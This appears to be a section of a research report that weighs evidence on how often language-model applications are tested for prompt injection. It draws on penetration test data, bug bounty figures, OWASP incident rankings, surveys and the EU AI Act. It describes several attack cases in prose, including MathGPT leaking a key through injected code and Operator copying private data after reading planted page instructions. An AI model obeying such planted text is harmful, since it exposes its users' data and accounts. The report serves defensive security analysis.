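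Checking a random sample by hand is a practical compromise. For *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of attacks on AI coding tools, two researchers independently reviewed 339 of 2,826 automated results and agreed with each other in 98% of cases on whether an attack had occurred. That shows the question was clear enough for people to answer consistently, but it doesn't measure how often the automated results were right. Jannawar did compare an automatic judge, a language model, with two security professionals. The judge agreed with them on 94.5% of 91 records, and none of the disagreements confused a clear success with a clear failure.

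Testers also need a comparison with harmless input. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes running the same models on the same documents without the injected text, then subtracting the rate at which the target behaviour still occurred. The paper also gives no severity estimate where a detector missed fewer than ten attacks, which would be a sensible rule for many test reports.

To be comparable, test results must also define success the same way. The Gray Swan competition asked attackers to hijack an agent without the user noticing, whereas CAISI's evaluation counted any completed attacker task. The competition's 3% and the evaluation's 57% therefore measure different things, and the models and attackers also differed.

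### How long a result stays valid

To repeat a test, another tester needs the exact model version, its settings, the attacks and the rules for judging success. Eric recorded a fingerprint of the model file and the five random seeds, which a company can do with a model it runs on its own computers. The shop rents its model and may not have access to the file, so its testers could at best rerun the test and expect a similar success rate.

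Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, can make test results look more stable than they are. At zero, the model nearly always gives the same answer, which makes a test easy to repeat. But if the live application uses a higher temperature, its customers will get replies that the testers never saw. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by asking a model each of 50 requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the software's default.

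An attack success rate measured on one model may not apply to its replacement. *Learning to Inject* reports that one standard attack succeeded in 20.2% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano but only 1.2% against GPT-5-nano. Switching to the newer model may still leave much of the problem unsolved, because attacks developed for that model could succeed more often. In CAISI's evaluation, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but it was more vulnerable to new attacks that the testers developed for it.

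In tests after the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Rerunning the attacks that worked on the shop's old model is therefore a good place to start if it moves to a cheaper, weaker one. If it moves to a stronger model, the same attacks may fail without showing much about how secure the new model is.

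An update can also improve a model in most respects and weaken it in one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the document. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model became worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the differences that developers should address.

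If the shop's employees paste customers' emails into the staff instruction box, switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could make this riskier even as the assistant gets better at handling hostile web pages. The testers would need to repeat the pasted-text tests before the shop relied on its old report, whatever the new model's overall score.

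## What penetration tests, bug bounties and incident records have found

Most of the attack success rates in the experiments come from systems that researchers chose or built for the purpose, whereas commercial tests and incident records cover applications that companies run. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) summarises penetration tests that the company carried out for customers. HackerOne (2025) publishes figures from its bug bounty platform, where companies pay outside researchers for valid reports of security flaws. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of public incident records for the latest edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications.

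Cobalt and HackerOne both sell security testing, including tests of AI, so they benefit commercially from alarming results. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* explains that the company gave the test data for its 2026 report to the Cyentia Institute for independent analysis. This offers some protection against biased calculations, but the data still come only from Cobalt's customers.

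| Record | What it counts | Whose applications it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Findings in test reports | Customers that paid for a penetration test | Applications that nobody paid to test |
| HackerOne | Valid reports from outside researchers | Customers that invited researchers to attack their AI | Flaws that researchers didn't look for |
| OWASP | Public records of flaws and harms | Anyone's, if somebody made the matter public | Everything that stayed private |

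None of these sources is a representative sample of language-model applications. They are useful for seeing which flaws turn up and whether companies fix them, but they can't show what share of companies test.

### What Cobalt's testers found

Cobalt has tested language-model applications since 2022. The table gives the most common findings from 2024, at all levels of severity.

| Finding | Share of findings | What it means |
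|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | Input becomes part of a database command |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% | The application passes on the model's output without checking it |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | Input overrides the developer's instructions |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | A planted script runs in other visitors' browsers |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% | Demanding requests slow the model down or run up its costs |
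| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% | The model reveals confidential data |
| Overreliance | 2.4% | People or software act on the model's mistakes |

The most common finding in tests of AI applications was therefore a flaw that developers have known how to prevent for about twenty years. Cobalt concludes that ordinary web security still matters, because attacks that start with prompt injection often succeed through an older weakness behind the model. The TicketOracle website experiment showed the same thing under controlled conditions.

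The percentages are shares of findings, not of applications, so prompt injection could be present in every application tested and still make up only about one in nine findings. For example, a tester might find six search forms on a shop's website that build SQL queries unsafely, plus one assistant that follows planted instructions. If the tester records each form separately, SQL injection makes up six of the seven findings, although the application has both problems.

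Cobalt doesn't give the number of findings behind the percentages, and it may be small. The smallest total that would produce all seven percentages is 165, with 32 findings for SQL injection and 19 for prompt injection. Larger totals also fit, but if the real total is close to 165, a few badly built applications could account for the whole gap between SQL injection and prompt injection.

Vulnerability labels also overlap. If a chat message makes the model write a harmful database query, one tester might record it as SQL injection and another as prompt injection.

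Even when testers agree on the label, the harm can vary widely. In one anonymised case that Cobalt's report classes as prompt injection, testers got an AI tutor for students to discuss topics unsuitable for their age. In another, they got a financial company's fraud detection system to reveal customers' personal data and part of its database structure. The report recommended better filters and instructions for the tutor. For the fraud system, its recommendations included limiting the model to the data fields it needed, which is easier to verify.

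In a third case, the model in a financial data analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data, but a tester obtained it by leading the model there in stages. Cobalt argues that automated scanners often miss flaws like this one. The company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells human testing, but the OWASP AI Exchange's advice on longer exchanges is consistent with it.

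### Why so many AI findings are serious

In its 2025 report, Cobalt rated 32% of the findings from language-model tests as high or critical risk. No other type of system it tested had a larger share. Cobalt's 2026 figure was again 32%, compared with 12% for findings of all kinds.

Part of this difference may arise because tests of AI applications report fewer minor findings. A test of an ordinary website might produce 25 findings, including 3 serious ones (12%), while a test of an AI application might produce 9, also including 3 serious ones (33%). Without the average number of serious findings per test, nobody can tell how much more dangerous the AI applications were.

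Customers may also test their riskiest AI applications first, and testers have to rate the results with scoring systems that fit agents poorly. A high share is still plausible for software that companies built quickly and connected to valuable data. The fraud detection case shows how a single weakness in a model can expose data that an ordinary web form would never have reached.

### Why serious findings stay open

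Customers had fixed 21% of the serious AI findings in Cobalt's 2025 report and 38% of the high-risk ones in the 2026 report. In both years this was the lowest rate for any type of application.

The increase is encouraging, but some of it may reflect the extra time customers have had to fix older findings. The 2025 report uses AI tests going back to 2022. If the 2026 report also includes older tests, its figure will count repairs made after the first report appeared. A fairer comparison would measure the share of each year's findings that customers fixed within, say, six months.

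The 38% fix rate for AI probably combines all customers' findings, so a comparison with other software should use Cobalt's overall fix rate of 52%. Cobalt also says that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. The 52% and 86% figures can both be true if a few organisations have a great many findings and fix few of them.

The serious AI findings that customers fixed took an average of 19 days to resolve, less than for any other type of test, but that average excludes the 79% still open. Cobalt takes the short average as a sign that customers fix the easy ones. A half-life, the time it takes to fix half of all findings, is harder to misread because it counts open findings too. For high-risk findings of every kind, Cobalt reports half-lives of 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the worst. Only 38% of AI findings have been fixed, so they may not have reached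 a half-life.

Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low fix rate largely to flaws in the models, which customers often can't repair themselves. The online shop, for example, can report such a flaw to its model's supplier, but the supplier may have other priorities.

Dependence on suppliers can't easily explain all the unfixed findings, though. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, which developers can fix in their own code, together made up 29.1% of the 2024 findings, and testers often rate them as serious. If customers had reliably fixed just those two, the share of serious findings fixed could well have exceeded 21%. This is only a rough check, because the two percentages cover different periods and severities, but it suggests that customers also left familiar flaws open. Separate fix rates for SQL injection and prompt injection would show whether they did, and Cobalt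 must have the data to calculate them.

Cobalt's 2025 report gives several organisational reasons that would apply to both. Security staff often join a project late, when there is pressure to launch, and few companies have people who know how to fix AI flaws. Budgets lag behind adoption, and in early 2025 few rules on AI security gave companies a reason to hurry. Cobalt concludes that many companies are in practice accepting the risk, sometimes without consciously deciding to.

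A company can act on a finding without closing it. If a shop responds to a test report by removing its assistant's refund tool, the finding about the model stays open and counts as unfixed in the fix rate, just as it would if the shop had ignored the report. To judge whether testing leads to action, a reader would need to know how many open findings had led to a restriction or a recorded decision to accept the risk.

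Cobalt advises customers not to wait for suppliers, and to block vulnerable models' access to data. David C gives similar advice for the NCSC. Cobalt also recommends continuous penetration testing, which it sells. More tests would find more flaws, but a company that fixes 38% of its serious findings might mainly end up with more unfixed ones.

### What bug bounty hunters report

Unlike a penetration tester, a bounty hunter chooses what to attack and normally earns money only for a valid report. If a programme receives no reports of prompt injection, its assistant may therefore be secure, or the hunters may have spent their time elsewhere.

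In 2025, 1,121 customer programmes on HackerOne had AI in scope, meaning that researchers had permission to attack it. That was 270% more than a year earlier, which implies about 300 programmes then. Reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210%, and valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540%.

The number of programmes grew to 3.7 times its earlier level and the number of AI reports to 3.1 times, so the average programme received about 16% fewer AI reports than before. This may be because many programmes had been open for less than a year. Reports of prompt injection grew to 6.4 times their earlier number, or about 73% more per programme. Hunters may have become better at finding it, or companies may have become more willing to accept it as a valid flaw.

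HackerOne doesn't say what share of its programmes the 1,121 represent. It names Anthropic among its customers, so the total may include model developers as well as companies that build applications on their models. The number is good evidence that permission to attack AI has become much more common among companies that already run bounty programmes.

The next report points to a sharp slowdown. HackerOne (2026) says that valid AI reports grew by 222% over two years. If this measure matches the one from 2025, 100 reports in the first year became 310 in the second and 322 in the third. Growth in the latest year would then have been

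`3.22 ÷ 3.10 − 1 ≈ 4%`

The figures by category give some reason to doubt that the measures are comparable. HackerOne highlights two-year increases of 557% for leaks of a developer's hidden instructions, 455% for misinformation and 264% for improper handling of a model's output. It doesn't mention prompt injection, which had grown by 540% in a single year according to the 2025 report. If prompt injection had held steady after that, its increase would have ranked second. Either reports of it fell, or the definitions or periods changed, or the company chose its examples for some other reason. The public summary gives no yearly counts, so the 4% is best treated as a reason not to assume that the growth in the 2025 report continued.

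A rise in AI reports doesn't necessarily mean that AI applications have become less secure. Misinformation is often a model's ordinary mistake, with no attacker involved. Searching for flaws has also become easier. In its 2025 report, HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous AI agents, on flaws of any kind.

### How much money goes to AI bounties

Payouts would help show how seriously companies take these reports, but HackerOne gives only totals. Its 2025 report lists $81 million in programme payouts, 13% more than the year before. From July 2025 to June 2026, programmes paid $89.1 million, up about 10% from the 2025 report's figure.

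Those totals give a rough upper limit for the AI share. The 13% increase amounted to about $9.3 million. If AI bounties grew in line with AI reports, to 3.1 times their earlier level, and other payouts did not fall, AI bounties rose by at most $9.3 million. They would then have gone from no more than $4.4 million to no more than about $14 million, or 17% of the total. The true share could be higher if the average AI bounty fell or other payouts shrank, and it could also be far lower.

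So AI was probably still a small part of the bounty business in 2025, despite growth rates such as 540%, which were measured from a low starting point.

Bounty programmes also struggle to keep up with repairs. HackerOne reports that, across all kinds of flaw, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62 in two years, while the number of open valid reports rose by 131%. As with the 19-day figure from the penetration tests, some flaws can be repaired faster while the number left unrepaired grows.

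### How OWASP used incidents to rank the risks

Earlier editions of OWASP's list for language-model applications relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs, a software security firm, that the team built classifiers to process the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or 14%, did not affect the ranking.

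The practitioners' vote counted for 75% of the result and the incidents for 25%. The project's leaders said a single noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who work on these systems. The incident data still had enough weight to move a risk noticeably when it differed sharply from the vote.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the two. Invicti also sells application security software.

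| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Agrees with incidents | Agrees with vote | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Close to incidents | Close to vote | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. It climbed further than any other risk except unbounded consumption, which also covers attacks that run up a model's costs.

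Prompt injection owes its first place entirely to the vote. A simple weighted average of the two rankings would probably have moved it down. If it came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, its average would be

`0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5`

If both rankings placed sensitive information disclosure second, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it first. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large lead in the vote counted for more, or applied further judgement.

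The vote may also be biased. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. In September OWASP announced four new sponsors, including sellers of AI security products. There is no sign that they influenced the ranking, and Wilson's main advice is to limit what agents can do, which developers can often do without buying anything. But people who work on prompt injection every day may well rate it higher than people who don't.

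### What counts as an incident

OWASP calls the collection a record of "real-world incidents", but a vulnerability database mostly lists known flaws, which attackers may never have used. A leak of thousands of customers' records can produce one entry, and so can a flaw that a researcher reported privately and the developer then repaired.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of similar size, shows how broad the term "incident" can become. Its June 2026 release has 7,725 entries, and nothing in its description identifies it as the collection OWASP used. According to its project page, it accepts real attacks, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and red-team findings. It also includes one entry for each type of attack in the scanner Garak, so some entries are tests that somebody could run. Each entry has a label for how carefully someone has checked it,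 and users can filter out the automatic ones.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates actual harm from demonstrations and argues that counts mixing the two are meaningless. This is slightly overstated, because a mixed count can still show which flaws researchers are finding. But most readers will expect a list of incidents to show which flaws have hurt people, and a mixed count can't do that.

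OWASP also publishes a much more selective round-up. According to Claw Times, the one for 1 January to 11 April 2026 described eight major incidents. In one, attackers used Claude to automate parts of an attack on Mexican government agencies. The agencies could not have prevented this by testing their own chatbots for prompt injection, because the attackers supplied the model themselves.

### Two incidents, by cause and consequence

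OWASP (2025) uses two earlier cases as examples in a guide to handling AI incidents. One involved MathGPT, a public website that answered math questions by running short programs that a language model wrote. Because the site ran whatever the model wrote, a visitor was able to use prompt injection to run other code on the server and obtain the secret key the site used to pay for its use of the model.

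The other case concerned Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a user's behalf. While logged in to the user's accounts, the agent read a page containing planted instructions. It then copied private details from one of those accounts to a page that an outsider could read.

Researchers demonstrated both attacks, and neither had a known victim, but each would be a serious finding in a penetration test. MathGPT's developers could contain the problem by running the model's programs in an isolated environment with no access to the key. Operator is harder to fix because an agent that books travel or answers messages has to be logged in to accounts.

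The 2026 list describes a closely related pattern that would be a concern for the online shop. In the passage quoted in NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, an outsider plants text in a channel that staff trust, such as support tickets. An employee's model reads the text and acts with the employee's permissions, for example by copying a database that the outsider could not have opened. The support ticket plays the same role as the file name in Hardy's confused deputy example.

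### Why the record contains so little prompt injection

OWASP attributes the gap between the vote and the data to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its argument that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti takes the low count as proof that the defences work.

Good defences can keep down the number of recorded incidents, but they are probably not the main reason it is low, because testers readily find prompt injection. It was the third most common finding in Cobalt's AI tests, and valid reports of it on HackerOne's platform grew more than sixfold in a year. Customers had also left most of their serious AI findings unfixed. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

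SQL injection still ranks second in the CWE list even though an effective fix exists, so having a fix evidently doesn't keep a flaw out of vulnerability databases.

The explanation also makes the ranking difficult to disprove, because it lets a small number of incidents justify first place just as a large number would have. To support it, OWASP would need evidence of attacks that defences stopped, such as logs of blocked attempts, or a comparison between companies with strong and weak protections. A collection of successful attacks and published flaws does not include this evidence.

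Under-reporting is at least as plausible. If the shop's testers find that the assistant follows planted instructions, they usually report it only to the shop. Hosted applications are also less likely to appear in a vulnerability database than products that customers install, because the company can change its own system without telling anyone to update. A company may also not know whether an incident has occurred. When Cobalt asked organisations whether they had suffered an AI security incident in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer.

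Voluntary databases have a similar weakness. MIT researchers who classify reports from the public AI Incident Database warn that it has sampling bias because people choose what to submit. It could easily overrepresent misinformation relative to prompt injection, since customers who get a wrong answer can see it and complain. If a planted instruction leaks a customer's address, the customer may see only the spam that follows and has no way to know that an attachment in a stranger's email caused it.

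Even when an incident becomes public, its classification could obscure the role of prompt injection. MathGPT's failure began with prompt injection, but a classifier might reasonably file it under improper output handling because the website ran the model's code. Operator's failure could be filed under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. Cobalt labeled its fraud detection case as both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. If OWASP's classifiers had to choose one main category for each incident and tended to choose the consequence, they would have undercounted prompt injection.

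Sorting incidents by consequence instead of cause can undercount prompt injection. Suppose 100 incidents all began with prompt injection, and 60 ended in a data leak, 30 in an unauthorised action and 10 in nothing worse than an odd reply. Prompt injection would have all 100 incidents if they were sorted by cause, but might have only 10 if they were sorted by consequence, with the other 90 counted under sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Those two risks did rank high in the incident data, as this kind of error would produce, though they may also simply be common.

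Automatic sorting can be careful. MIT reports that its language-model classifier agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But if experts disagree about whether MathGPT's failure was an injection or an output problem, the classifier's agreement with them doesn't determine which category the ranking should use.

OWASP could check this with little work by having two people read a random sample of 400 of the 6,639 sorted records and note the cause and the consequence separately. This sample would give the share that began with prompt injection to within about five percentage points. If the share were large, the incident data and the vote would disagree much less than they appear to. If it stayed tiny, classification would not explain the disagreement, and the remaining explanations would be that defences are strong, that affected companies are staying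 silent, or that attackers have so far found easier ways in.

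## Surveys of how many organisations test their AI applications

Surveys, unlike penetration test reports and incident databases, can include organisations that don't test their AI applications. Cobalt, which sells security assessments of products that use generative AI, commissioned an early 2025 survey of 450 security practitioners, managers and executives. Of these, 66% said their organisations regularly assess the security of such products, and 33% said theirs don't.

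One headline in Cobalt's report says that only one-third of respondents regularly test their AI deployments, but the paragraph beneath it says that one-third do not. Two later passages give the share that do as 66%, so the headline is almost certainly a mistake.

The correct figure is still hard to interpret because Cobalt did not publish the survey question. It describes the activity as "regular security assessments, including penetration testing". Some respondents may have read penetration testing as a requirement, and others as one example of an assessment. If it was just an example, a company that only sends its AI suppliers a yearly questionnaire could answer yes.

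Cobalt's breakdown by industry needs even more caution. Cobalt reports that only 33% of respondents in education regularly assess their generative AI products, and suggests that the sector overestimates its security. The report's other education figures are 67% and 100%, so all of these percentages could come from as few as three respondents.

### Cobalt's figures for 2026

Cobalt's January 2026 press release, *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, says that "only one-third of organizations" regularly assess their AI deployments. The release is based on a survey of 150 senior security leaders. Tarre (2026) repeated the figure for the trade press in *AI security drives demand for faster pentesting models*.

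Taken at face value, the two surveys show regular testing falling by half in a year. Chance can't explain a drop that large, since random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about 4 points for the first survey and 8 for the second. The January survey may have used a different question or reached a different kind of company. Somebody may also have copied the mistaken headline from 2025, since the fraction is the same and the release gives no source for it. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) says in its discussion of AI flaws that "most organizations are testing". Unless Cobalt publishes the January question and the number of people who chose each answer, the one-third figure is poor evidence of either a decline or a low level of testing.

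The research firm Emerald Research carried out Cobalt's main survey for 2026, which had 450 respondents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 86% of organisations deploy suppliers' tools without proof of security testing. This figure covers third-party software of every kind, so it isn't a measure of AI testing. It also doesn't mean that 86% of the tools were untested, because a supplier may have tested its product without sending the customer a report, and an organisation might count towards the 86% because of a single tool.

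The 86% does matter to companies that buy an AI application instead of building one. If the online shop had bought its support assistant ready-made, it could have asked the supplier for a test report. Cobalt's figure suggests that few buyers insist on one.

### The gap between leaders and practitioners

The *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026*, which gives its survey sample as 455, reports that 57% of security leaders believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing findings, compared with 15% of practitioners. This 42-point gap does not measure how much AI testing organisations do, and the deadlines apply to findings in general, not only to those from AI applications.

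The gap still affects how much trust to place in surveys of testing, because it shows that the answer can depend heavily on who gives it. A sample made up entirely of leaders would have reported that 57% of organisations meet their deadlines. An even mix of leaders and practitioners would have reported

`0.5 × 57% + 0.5 × 15% = 36%`

Leaders may overestimate testing in the same way, although Cobalt has published no comparison. If they do, the January figure is even stranger, because a survey of only senior leaders should have found more testing than the mixed survey of 2025.

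The same report says that 60% of security teams need better capability for testing language models. The rate of testing could still be high or low, since a team that tests badly and a team that doesn't test at all could both report that need.

### Surveys that testing firms did not run

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, written with the consultancy Accenture, has the most encouraging figure from outside the testing business. The Forum asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. The share answering yes rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the latest survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including company executives, academics and public-sector cybersecurity leaders.

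The 64% combines the 40% that review their AI tools periodically and the 24% that check them once. The 40% is more comparable to the yearly penetration test in the payment-card rules. Both figures measure whether a process exists, and that process might consist of reading the supplier's security documents. "AI tools" also covers much more than the applications an organisation has built. A bank that approves a writing assistant for its staff could answer yes without having examined its own customer chatbot.

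The British government's figures are much lower. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the research firm Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Ipsos used a random sample, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, so the respondents were not chosen for their interest in security.

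About 31% of the businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no such plans. Even a rule against pasting customers' details into a public chatbot would presumably count as a security practice.

Including businesses that were only considering AI is a little unfair, because they had nothing to protect yet. DSIT doesn't give a separate figure for the 21% of businesses that had already adopted AI tools, but its percentages set an upper limit. Businesses with AI security practices were 24% of the 31% that had adopted or were considering AI, or about 7% of all businesses. Even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters.

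For an earlier British survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, interviewers telephoned 350 businesses in January and February 2024, all of which were using or considering AI. The research firm's summary, IFF Research's *DSIT* (2025), says that 47% had no security practices specific to AI. These results don't show that the share with such practices later fell from 53% to 24%, because the 53% may include people who didn't know, the 2024 survey covered only nine sectors, and the questions differed. DSIT's *AI cyber security survey*, the technical report, says that businesses had to summarise the practices they had, or those they planned for future AI.

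Two further surveys come from companies that sell security products. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) describes SandboxAQ's July 2025 survey of just over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU. Of the organisations surveyed, 79% were using AI in live systems, but only 28% had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment. The word "full" probably excluded many partial tests, which would help explain why the figure is so far below Cobalt's 66%.

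The other is Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), which uses a survey by Cybersecurity Insiders. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* reports that the survey covered 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals in early 2026. It found that 56% of organisations had no formal process for testing the security of generative AI applications, or tested them only ad hoc, so at most 44% had a formal process.

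Some of the other 56% may have had little to test, since 30% of the organisations were not running generative AI in live systems. If everyone answered both questions, and every organisation with a formal process was among the 70% running generative AI in live systems, then 63% of that group had a formal process. The true figure is probably lower, because some organisations set up a process before they launch anything.

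### Security reviews, penetration tests and prompt-injection tests

These surveys do not clearly distinguish between reviewing an AI application's security in some way (for example, by checking the supplier's documents), paying for a penetration test, and having a test that includes prompt injection. None of the published percentages measures prompt-injection testing.

| Survey | Respondents | Result | What the result measures |
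|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt, early 2025 | 450 security staff | 66% | Regular assessments of generative AI products, which may include penetration tests |
| SandboxAQ, July 2025 | Just over 100 security leaders | 28% | A full security assessment specific to AI |
| DSIT, August to December 2025 | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI | 24% | Any security practice for AI |
| Cobalt, January 2026 | 150 senior security leaders | One-third | Regular assessments of AI deployments |
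| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 804 leaders and experts | 64% | A process for assessing AI tools before deployment |
| Check Point, early 2026 | 1,042 security and IT professionals | At most 44% | A formal process for testing generative AI applications |

The online shop could answer yes in all six surveys without anyone having tested its assistant with a planted instruction. It might have a written AI policy, check suppliers' documents before each purchase, and hire a firm every year to test the assistant's login page and database, which the firm could do well without trying prompt injection.

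Check Point comes closest to giving a figure for prompt-injection testing. It reports that, because 56% lack a formal process, many applications reach live use "without structured prompt-injection testing". This is a reasonable inference, but the 56% comes from a question about security testing in general. Some formal processes might omit prompt injection, so the true rate of prompt-injection testing could be well below 44%. It could conceivably be above 44% if one-off tests count, since those might focus almost entirely on prompt injection.

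Cobalt and Check Point both asked about prompt injection in their surveys, but not about testing for it. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, 30% of respondents named it among their company's greatest concerns, compared with 46% for the disclosure of sensitive information. In Check Point's survey, 22% thought their web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website, were effective against attacks such as prompt injection, and 13% could block malicious prompts in real time. These figures don't show how many companies test for prompt injection, since a company can worry about the attack or buy a filter for it without testing whether it works.

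Asking companies whether they "red-team" their AI would not show what testing they do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners and found two main ways of defining the term, which depended on their training and research background. One participant described red teaming as a search through every possible combination of text. Someone with that definition and someone who thinks of red teaming as a simulated break-in could give a survey the same answer while doing quite different work.

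The term "penetration test" is not much clearer when the target is an AI system. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports on 50 firms that sell AI security services, surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. The firms mentioned penetration testing more often than any other service. It often included attacks on the model's behaviour, but firms tended to use their own methods instead of standard ones, so a customer who had bought an "AI penetration test" might not know whether it covered prompt injection. Among the 47 firms that answered a question about expanding, 71% said that substantially more client demand would encourage them to offer more AI security services. Most suppliers would welcome more customers, so this is only weak evidence that demand is low.

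A better survey would first ask whether the organisation runs a language-model application, and then whether a tester had tried in the past 12 months to make it follow instructions planted in text it reads, such as an email or a web page. Describing the attack would work better than naming it, because a company that ordered a test for data leaks may have had a prompt-injection test without knowing the term. A separate question about instructions typed directly into the application would show whether testers had tried only this easier attack.

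### Comparison with web applications

There is no sound figure for how many web applications undergo security tests, so nobody can say how far AI applications lag behind. The closest figure comes from the British government's survey, in which 13% of businesses had carried out a penetration test of some kind in the previous 12 months. The published figure doesn't separate tests of websites from tests of office networks, and the businesses surveyed include many small firms with no web application of their own.

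Survey results depend heavily on the sample, so the 13% and Cobalt's 66% don't show that AI products are tested five times as often as everything else. Cobalt surveyed security professionals, and in its 2026 survey 97% said they were adding AI to their software and services, whereas 45% of British businesses said that AI wasn't relevant to them.

Comparing answers within the British survey avoids that problem. About 7% of all businesses had any security practice for AI, roughly half the share that had carried out a penetration test. Much of that difference is because few businesses use AI. But even among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, only 24% had a security practice for it. By comparison, 52% of all businesses had taken at least one of the listed steps to identify ordinary cyber risks, such as a risk assessment or a mock phishing exercise.

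Penetration testing is thus a minority practice across the economy. For AI, the relevant group is organisations that run language-model applications, particularly applications that read outsiders' text or act through tools. The British survey doesn't identify these organisations, and the surveys that come closer to covering them questioned security professionals. None of the surveys shows that most of these organisations test for prompt injection.

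## Laws, official guidance and contracts that call for testing

The testing rules of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, would allow the online shop to launch its support assistant in the EU without testing it for prompt injection. The Act treats software that evaluates job candidates, like the system in David C's example, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them, but no article of the Act requires them to try prompt injection.

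### High-risk systems under the AI Act

A system is classed as high-risk because of its purpose, not because an attacker could easily fool it. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Neither list includes customer support, even when an AI assistant can pay out money.

*Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter "their use, outputs or performance". It also lists AI-specific attacks that providers must address "where appropriate": data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

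The wording fits prompt injection well, although the list doesn't name it. A hidden line in a CV is an input designed to make the model err, and it changes the system's output. An invitation to apply doesn't authorise anyone to change how the software scores applicants, so a provider would have a weak argument that the candidate is not an "unauthorised third party" because the employer asked for the CV.

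Article 15 describes a result and doesn't mention tests. The duty to test comes from Article 9, which requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market to make sure it meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". An attack success rate fits this wording. For example, a provider could decide in advance that a hidden instruction may succeed at most 1% of the time, but it would then need about 299 attempts without a success to support that figure. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

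Together, these articles make some kind of security test compulsory for high-risk systems but let the provider choose the attacks. A provider whose software reads documents from strangers would struggle to justify not testing for indirect prompt injection. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also treats test reports as evidence of compliance.

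*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. One gap is that the article's second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity. Two providers could therefore both report "appropriate" security using quite different tests.

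The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. This includes an employer that builds its own CV-screening tool, while one that buys the tool is a deployer and has separate duties, such as following the provider's instructions. Fraunhofer FOKUS applies Article 15 to deployers as well, but Article 16 makes providers responsible for compliance.

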